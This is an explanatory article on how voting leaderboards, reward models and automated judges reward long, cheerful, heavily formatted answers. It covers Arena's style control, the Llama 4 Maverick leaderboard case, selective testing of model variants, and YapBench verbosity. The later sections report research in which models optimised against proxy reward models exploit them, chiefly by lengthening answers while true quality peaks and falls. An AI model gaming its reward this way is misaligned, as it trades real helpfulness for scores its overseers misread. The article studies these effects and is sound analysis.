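Arena's leaderboard dataset now contains rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. A third-party tracker, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, listed the style-controlled ranking as the default view for text in October 2026. For search, however, Arena went back to the ranking without style control as the default in August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, because style affected votes differently there and the company wanted to study how.

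In May 2026 Arena added two more terms, for votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left. The other corrects for the advantage a model had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Correcting for position is much easier to justify than correcting for headings, because headings may improve an answer, while appearing on the left doesn't.

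### Tone and emoji

By 2025 many new models were noticeably more cheerful than earlier ones. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a post on Arena's blog that April, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the regression to cover this. They counted emoji and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of each model's replies into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive".

| Term | Coefficient |
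|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |

Voters favoured warmth and disliked a flat or slightly dismissive tone, but even the largest tone coefficient was less than a fifth of the length coefficient. Emoji made almost no difference once the regression included the other terms. The new adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7.

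The effect looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't control for which model wrote the answer or how long it was, so they probably overstate the effect of cheerfulness itself. Surprisingly, very negative answers also beat neutral ones, winning 54% of the time. This is probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed when it won't.

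Flattery may affect votes less than people often assume. Liu (2026), an independent analysis of Arena's published votes, tested eleven features of the text, including a simple sycophancy score, and found no significant link between that score and winning. But such a crude score could easily miss subtle flattery.

### What happened when researchers planted the flaws

These results all come from answers that models happened to write. For more control, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, created answers with known faults. They chose 40 questions that needed no special expertise, had GPT-4 answer each one in twelve ways, and edited by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions.

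Six of the versions were about 100 words long. One was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors, and one had about three major errors. The other two were factually correct but written as if by learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The remaining six versions had the same variations but were about 50 words long.

The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major errors were easy to spot. For example, an answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute.

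The judges were 377 crowd workers in the United States and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. The crowd workers judged all 5,280 comparisons, which included each pair of answers in both orders, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. The experts judged a sample of 200. The language models GPT-4 and Claude-1 also judged the answers, and they too leaned towards longer text.

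| Version of the answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

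These are Elo ratings on the same 400-point scale as Arena's. Among crowd workers, three major errors lowered a 100-word answer's rating by 66 points, while halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121. The ratings imply that a crowd worker would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one about 58% of the time. The long answer with major errors also rated ten points higher than the long one that was correct but ungrammatical, which is close to a tie.

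The experts did considerably better than the crowd workers. In their ratings, major errors lowered an answer's score by 270 points and halving its length lowered it by 133, so they would have picked the long answer with major errors over the short correct one only 31% of the time. They also rated ungrammatical but correct answers far above answers with major errors, at least at 100 words. Wu and Aji's main finding, that judges preferred factual errors to brevity or bad grammar, therefore fits the crowd workers much better than the experts.

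Asking the judges to rate accuracy separately, as Wu and Aji did, barely helped the crowd tell correct answers from wrong ones. The crowd's accuracy rating was 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors.

These numbers may not apply directly to Arena. The crowd workers were paid to judge answers to other people's questions, while Arena's voters ask their own and may care more about the answers. A 100-word answer is also short by current standards, since the median in Zilinskas and colleagues' data was 691 tokens. None of the planted differences involved headings or bold text. The crowd's preference for length is easier to excuse than its tolerance of Floga and wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a correct answer of 100 words can hold more useful advice than one of 50. Wu and Aji also point out that level of detail was one of their judging criteria.

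### Whether style is part of quality

One argument against adjusting the votes for length and formatting is that headings and lists are meant to help readers. Someone who can't sleep may find a numbered list of things to do tonight easier to use than a dense sentence with the same advice. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average and reduced the mental effort that learners reported. The studies were about teaching materials, so their results may not apply to chatbots. But if the cues do help, a ranking that removes their effect measures the usefulness of answers less well. The same is true of length when the longer answer is more complete.

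The rival explanation is that people vote quickly and reward answers that look like they took effort. Wu and Aji's crowd workers seem to have done this. The most suggestive evidence since then comes from Scale AI, which found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after it adjusted for length and formatting. A delay adds nothing to the text, but Scale AI guesses that people subconsciously take it as a sign of deeper thought. It concedes that the pattern could have another explanation. One possibility is that a model sometimes produces a better answer when it spends longer on a prompt.

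Length can also affect what people believe about an answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people had given to 29,347 answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings among answers to the same prompt. An increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, after controlling for which model wrote the answer. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, which they may or may not have been.

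*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer, but that higher preference was associated with worse accuracy and harmlessness.

In Compar:IA's data, one standard deviation more bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning in conversations with a single prompt, but only 7% higher odds in those where the user had sent at least two prompts before voting. Perhaps people rely less on appearances once they have seen more of what a model can do. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or may have reacted differently to the first answers, so the comparison can't show that longer conversations make people less susceptible to bold text.

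Both explanations are probably true of some votes, but style control provides no way to determine how many of the 43 points in the earlier example a ranking should remove.

### Why more votes won't settle it

Suppose that a vote depends on how good the two answers are and also, separately, on how long they look. Let q be the difference in quality between the two answers, z the normalised difference in length, and g the pull that length has on voters regardless of quality:

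P(A wins) = σ(q + g·z)

Nobody can observe q directly. The regression uses β_A − β_B in its place, which is the difference between the two models' general strengths. But the quality of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt, and a longer answer may be better because it includes a step that the shorter one left out. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the working makes an answer both longer and better. If each unit of z brings r units of extra quality, then q = β_A − β_B + r·z, and

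P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + (g + r)·z)

The votes only reveal the sum, g + r. LMSYS would have got its 0.249 if length alone had swayed voters and the extra text was worthless (g = 0.249, r = 0). It would have got the same number if voters cared only about substance and longer answers had more of it (g = 0, r = 0.249). Style control removes a bias in the first case but takes away votes that the model earned in the second. r could even be negative, because models may pad their weakest answers, and g would then be greater than 0.249. Ten million more votes would give a very precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't show how to divide it between g and r.

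The terms for the models' strengths don't solve this, although they do remove stable differences between models. In the French data, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning before those terms were added and 11% higher odds after. The remaining association comes from answers that are longer or more heavily formatted than usual for the pair of models involved. Style control then uses that estimate to adjust for the models' general habits. But the same correction may not be right for a model that always writes at length and one that does so only when the question requires it.

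Liu tried to control for quality by looking at evenly matched models. A formula that used only the eleven text features ranked a randomly chosen winning answer above a randomly chosen losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 58.5% for pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 in mismatched pairs to 0.14 in close ones, so much of the apparent advantage of length may come from strong models writing more. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched, but a figure of 58.5% is too low to support that. The comparison also doesn't hold quality constant, because two models with the same win rate can give answers of very different quality to a particular prompt.

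The effects of different style features are also hard to separate, because long answers usually have more of each feature. When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031. In the French data, lists were associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning when they were the only style term, 6.6% when other formatting was included, and 1.7% when length and language were included too. Length dominated LMSYS's results, while bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning in the French study. The two teams scaled their measures differently, so the sizes of their coefficients aren't comparable.

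Another way to test style control is to check whether adjusted rankings agree better with benchmarks that don't involve voting. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such benchmarks. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks, but every difference was small enough to be due to chance. The index also didn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, two of the models that style control moves the most. These comparisons therefore don't show that style control makes a ranking a better guide to capability. They also can't show whether it makes the ranking a better guide to good writing, because the benchmarks don't measure how well an answer reads.

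An arena could better separate the effect of formatting from that of content by randomly assigning voters to see the same answer with or without its headings and bold text. LMSYS said in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomised trials. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending them to arenas.

Length would be harder to test than formatting, because doubling an answer's length means adding either substance or padding. If the formatted version did win more votes, that would show that formatting causes people to prefer an answer, but not why. They might prefer it because it looks thorough or because they understood it better. To find out, researchers would have to test what readers understood as well as ask which answer they liked.

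## Choosing and training models for a voting leaderboard: the Llama 4 case

Arena voters tend to pick long, cheerful and well-formatted answers, and a developer who wants a high place on the leaderboard can produce a model that gives them. The developer can enter many versions of a model and publish the one that wins the most votes, or train a model on conversations from the arena. The best-known case is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025 and advertised with a score from a different version of the model.

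### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April as two models that anyone could download, Scout and the larger Maverick. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as Arena was then called.

That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The word "experimental" was easy to miss. Willison, a software developer, reported the second place in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction saying that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

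Testers soon complained that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the difference remained even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

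Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In a statement on 8 April (quoted in Willison, 2025), Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a custom model tuned for human preference. Arena promised to update its policies and test the downloadable Maverick. Wiggers reported in TechCrunch that Arena also apologised (*Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*).

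The downloadable version did far worse. The Decoder found it in 32nd place on 12 April, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post from 11 April that gives the same rank. Wiggers points out that it ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, so length and formatting, at least as that adjustment measures them, probably don't explain a gap of thirty places. Tone may explain some of the rest, since Arena's later adjustment for cheerfulness also lowered the experimental version. Its answers may also have been better in substance, but checking that would require comparing both versions' answers to the same prompts. Ranks also don't show how large the gap in score is, because, as The Decoder notes, score differences between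 models are often marginal.

### Meta's denials and LeCun's remark

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the uneven quality on hosting services, which were still adjusting their software because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready.

Neither answer addresses the Arena score, because a model can win votes without having seen any test questions. According to Tech Edition, Meta itself explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

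Hosting faults may still account for some of the complaints. Others concerned Maverick's poor handling of long texts, which Arena could hardly have detected because it limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time. In a test of how well models follow long stories, run by the site Fiction.live, Maverick scored 28.1% on texts of 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

The downloadable Maverick did respectably on standard tests. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on an index of seven benchmarks, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o. But voters didn't much like it, and for about a week the experimental version's score hid this.

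The affair came up again in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was leaving the company. In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, an interview for the Financial Times, Heikkilä quotes him as admitting that the "results were fudged a little bit". She then paraphrases him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Some reports, including Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, present this paraphrase as LeCun's own words.

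LeCun's remark is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. He had set up Meta's fundamental research lab, but a separate unit developed Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different approach, and he told Heikkilä that language models are a dead end for superintelligence. It is unclear from the interview which results he meant. But his remark is consistent with the announcement, in which Meta cited the experimental version's Arena score while offering another version for download.

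### Why the best of many variants scores too high

Meta had been testing many unreleased models on Arena under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 in the month before Llama 4's release, plus 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March. The researchers identified the models by asking each one who had made it, so some of the attributions may be wrong. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and the team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

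Testing many variants raises a developer's best score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of one model under different codenames, each with a true rating of 1400. Different people vote on each copy, so the measured ratings scatter around 1400, with a standard error (the typical size of this scatter) of, say, 10 points.

The highest of the 27 ratings can never be lower than the first copy's rating, and it is usually higher. Its average must therefore be higher too. Singh and colleagues write this as

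E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

where β̂_k is the measured strength of variant k and N is the number of variants. The size of the excess depends on N. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single copy has an 84% chance of landing less than 10 points too high. The chance that all 27 copies do so is 0.84²⁷, or about 1%.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, at a standard error of 10 |
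|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Going from one to ten adds 15 points, while another forty add only 7.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. If the models in each battle are evenly matched and no voter declares a tie, the standard error of a rating after n votes is roughly 347/√n points. That is 10 points after 1,200 votes, and Arena can list a model after 1,000.

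Twenty points can also move a model up many places on a crowded leaderboard, even though a 20-point lead over a rival means winning only 53% of the votes. For the week of 16 November 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the top model at 1527 points, the seventh at 1503 and the eighteenth at 1490. An extra 20 points would have taken the eighteenth model into the top seven.

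### When the variants really differ

The models a company tests normally differ from one another, rather than being 27 copies of the same model. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer usually finishes with several candidates, each better at some tasks than at others, and has to choose one. The developer may choose a candidate because it has a clear lead on Arena.

The winner of such a contest is partly lucky and partly better at winning votes. Let s be the standard error of a rating and τ the spread (standard deviation) of the variants' true ratings. If both follow normal distributions, the winner's average lead over the family's average is about 2.0 × √(τ² + s²) for 27 variants. True strength accounts for a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of that lead, and luck accounts for the rest. With s at 10 points, the results are:

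| Spread of true ratings | Winner's measured lead | Part due to true strength | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 40 | 82 | 78 | 5 |

The more the variants differ in true strength, the more of the winner's lead is real. But "true strength" here means only the ability to win votes. Suppose that half of the variance in true ratings comes from how useful the answers are and half from padding and emoji that please voters without helping them, and that the two are unrelated. In the row with a spread of 20 points, the chosen variant would then gain about 18 points from each. The company would have made its model wordier just by choosing that variant, perhaps without meaning to.

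Deliberate tuning matters more for Maverick than luck does, because it can create much larger differences than chance. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. It hasn't published the ratings of its 27 variants, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much it gained by choosing among them.

### The simulations and the field test

Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing. Their paper's summary box gives a gain of about 100 points in the best score from testing 10 variants, while the detailed account gives a gain of about 50 from testing 20. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't both come from the same simulation. If measured ratings are normally distributed, a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from 20 requires about 27, so the gain depends almost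 entirely on the spread the researchers assume.

Their test on the real Arena is more informative, though much smaller. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release.

| Models entered | Lower rating | Higher rating | Models ranked between them |
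|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 1052 (+21/−22) | 1069 (+19/−23) | 4 |
| Two different versions | 1059 (+18/−23) | 1097 (+29/−25) | 9 |

The identical copies ended up 17 points apart, and their intervals overlap heavily. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of nearly 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. As Arena objected, the difference was ordinary statistical noise, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise. Four other models, apparently from other developers, would have ranked between the two copies.

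The two different versions were 38 points apart, a little over two standard errors of the difference. Their intervals barely overlap, and the gap is probably at least partly real. One pair of models is too few to estimate how much developers typically gain, and Cohere's variants may have differed more or less than Meta's did.

### Training on arena conversations

A company that tests models on Arena also gets data, because it sees every prompt that voters send to a model it runs on its own servers. An earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also allowed a company testing an unreleased model to receive up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

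Past prompts are useful because prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated about a fifth of them on average. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word.

Arena's voters also have particular interests. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A company could use that information without training on the conversations, for example by giving more weight to existing training data on the topics voters ask about.

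To measure the benefit of training on Arena conversations, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters, using the same number of training steps but varying the share of examples from Arena. The other examples came from Cohere's own collection, which covered instruction-following, mathematics, code and several languages. Each copy then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

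| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's rating scale, a win rate of 23.5% corresponds to a deficit of about 205 points, 42.7% to about 51, and 49.9% to almost none, so the first 30% of arena data produced most of the gain. Singh and colleagues made little effort to optimise the training, and they think large companies with more data could gain more.

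Arena objected that no human had voted on any of these answers, and automated judges also tend to favour long ones. Singh and colleagues had anticipated Arena's objection, noting that ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in many different ways, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained specifically on arena data would gain as much with human voters as it does with GPT-4o.

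ArenaHard's prompts also come from Arena's users, so it can reasonably test whether arena data helps with arena prompts, but not whether it makes a model better in general. Some of the improvement may come from learning what kinds of requests to expect, or how the answers in arena conversations look, much as a model can practise multiple-choice questions before taking MMLU. Since the prompts come from real people, the model could also have become more helpful to anyone who asks such questions. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

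The MMLU results are weak evidence for Singh and colleagues' claim that the gains were specific to Arena. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points with 30% arena data but by only 0.6 points with 70%, so it did not decline steadily as the share of arena data rose. With one training run per mixture, a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. Training on chat data was also unlikely to raise a multiple-choice score much, even if it improved chat outside Arena. A better test would have been a blind vote by people who don't use Arena, using their own prompts.

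### Arena's reply

In its first reaction to the paper, quoted by The Decoder, Arena said that if testing before release helps companies fit their models to "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". LMArena's longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputes much of the paper in detail.

Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena's systems could handle. Since the start of 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including image models, two or three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic labs, and suspected that only some developers knew they could test models privately. Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that all developers could test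 several variants.

Arena dismissed the 100-point simulation because the researchers had chosen its variance arbitrarily. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That seems about right if the variants are equally strong and the gain is due to luck. The rough formula above gives a standard error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and an average excess of about 14 points for the best of 50, which ties would reduce somewhat. But Arena's figure leaves out whatever a developer gains by choosing a variant that really is better at attracting votes.

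Arena regards that part of the gain as legitimate. It argues that any sizeable increase must come from real improvements, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a strong argument if votes are a good measure of quality. A company that tests 27 versions and releases the one people like most has listened to its users, unlike one that chooses by mathematics score. The argument is weaker where voters reward length or cheerfulness for its own sake, because choosing the most popular version then selects for those traits too.

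It also depends on the company releasing the version that won. Meta tuned one model to please voters but released a different one to the public, so people who downloaded Maverick didn't even get the benefits of the tuning.

### What the rules now allow

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address that substitution. A company that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the released version. An April 2026 version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose a system prompt for a public model on Arena, which could have let a company change a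 model's style without changing the model itself. The current rules no longer include that permission.

Arena has also tried to reduce the effect of luck. If a company tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In its 2025 reply, Arena set the threshold at 2,000 new votes and applied it only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule applies however many models the company tested, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

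New votes are effective at reducing the part of a model's lead that comes from luck. Suppose the best of 27 equally good variants is rated 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, and Arena then adds 2,000 new ones. The new votes are unbiased, so the excess falls to about 20 × 1,200/3,200, or 7.5 points, and it keeps shrinking as more people vote. But new voters will like padding and emoji as much as the earlier ones did, so the part of the lead that comes from those will remain.

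Developers may still privately test several variants before a release and withdraw any of them early, though they can't stop a test of a model that is already public. Arena shares the results with them privately, along with conversation data to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, suggesting three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena adopted neither proposal. It has a commercial interest because it sells evaluations to AI companies, but it also needs the public to trust its ranking. Arena adds a codenamed model's score to the public leaderboard only if the company decides to release that model, so someone looking up a high score still can't see how many other versions the company tried.

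## How reward models and automated judges make answers long and formulaic

Instead of waiting for readers to vote, developers can use reward models and automated judges to score far more answers than people could read, and can train a language model to produce answers that score well. These scorers imitate human taste imperfectly, so training pushes the model towards answers that the scorer overrates as well as answers that are better.

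### What a reward model learns from pairs of answers

When developers fit a reward model to people's choices, a program calculates a loss for each pair of answers from their two scores:

loss = −log σ(R_chosen − R_rejected)

If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The program repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

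The loss depends only on which answer won, so the network can use any feature that helps to predict winners. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of the pairs, and length is the only feature the network has learned so far. The loss is then smallest if the network scores the longer answer 0.41 points higher, because σ(0.41) is 60%. The network will learn to favour length in this way even if people chose the longer answers for their extra advice and would have disliked padding.

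Singhal, Xu and colleagues found this shortcut in reward models trained on three public datasets (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023). WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers to each conversation and was told to be unhelpful when writing the worse one.

Longer answers were preferred only slightly more often than shorter ones in all three datasets, but the correlation between an answer's length and the reward model's score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so length must have been a large part of what it had learned.

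Balancing didn't always help. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62 afterwards. Another change to the reward model's training halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy, so a reward model doesn't have to depend this heavily on length.

### How true quality peaks and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer keeps optimising a language model against an imperfect reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human readers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its score from the larger reward model, which they treated as true quality.

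The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection: the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. More candidates mean more optimisation. The KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root. True quality, measured from the starting model's average, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β).

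With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates to reach.

| Candidates (n) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Between 1,400 and 60,000 candidates, true quality falls by 7%. The proxy's score rises by about 27% if it grows in proportion to d, as it roughly did at large distances in the experiments. A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. The first 16 candidates provide nearly four fifths of the gain in true quality.

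Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d(α − β log d), but moved the model much further for the same improvement. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the attainable quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy predicted the labels barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

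Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for higher scores would increase both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. True quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. The proxy's errors were therefore probably more systematic, and perhaps worst in the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds.

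Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, found it in methods that train a model directly on preference pairs. The formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

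Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets limits the gain. Once K exceeds the data term, further optimisation can't increase the gain and may do harm.

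Because of the logarithm, adding preference data helps only slowly. With p set to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. Experiments over that range used a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best attainable quality grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

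None of these studies asked people to read the answers. A large reward model may miss the same flaws as the small ones trained on its choices. If so, human ratings would peak earlier than these curves suggest.

### How much of the reward was for length

Singhal and colleagues then used their reward models in training, applying RLHF to existing assistants with 7 billion parameters each. Answers grew longer on all three datasets, and the researchers measured how much of the higher reward came from the extra length.

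"A Long Way to Go" groups answers by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and compares reward scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer meets the target of L tokens. The last two columns of the table show how often each trained model beat its starting model, as judged by a panel of simulated annotators built from OpenAI models.

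| Dataset | Tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins after RLHF | Wins after length-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the comparison within groups rested on little data. Few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

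Training on length alone did almost as well as RLHF, but length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the length-trained model averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to write more descriptively to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and won only 53%.

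Attempts to limit length during training reduced measured quality. The stronger KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but simulated annotators preferred the ordinary RLHF model's answers 55% to 45%. The annotators may be biased towards longer answers, so people might have judged the shorter ones more favourably.

These experiments compared the same model before and after training, so they show that preference training made the answers longer. They used small models, public data and 2023 methods, so the size of the effect in a current commercial assistant is unknown.

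### Long answers to short questions

Whether an assistant's answer is too long depends on what the question needed. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a benchmark that tries to measure this excess length. Each of its 304 prompts can be answered adequately with a very short reply. Some prompts are empty or unclear, such as a row of dots, so the assistant only needs to ask for clarification. Others ask for a single fact or line of code.

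For each prompt, the team wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that is still correct and clear. The excess is the number of characters a model writes beyond that, not counting formatting marks:

excess = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the minimal answer)

"George Orwell" is enough to answer the question of who wrote *1984*. It has 13 characters, so a correct answer of 113 characters has an excess of 100. The benchmark takes the median excess for each of three kinds of prompt and averages the medians.

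| Model | Unclear prompt | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
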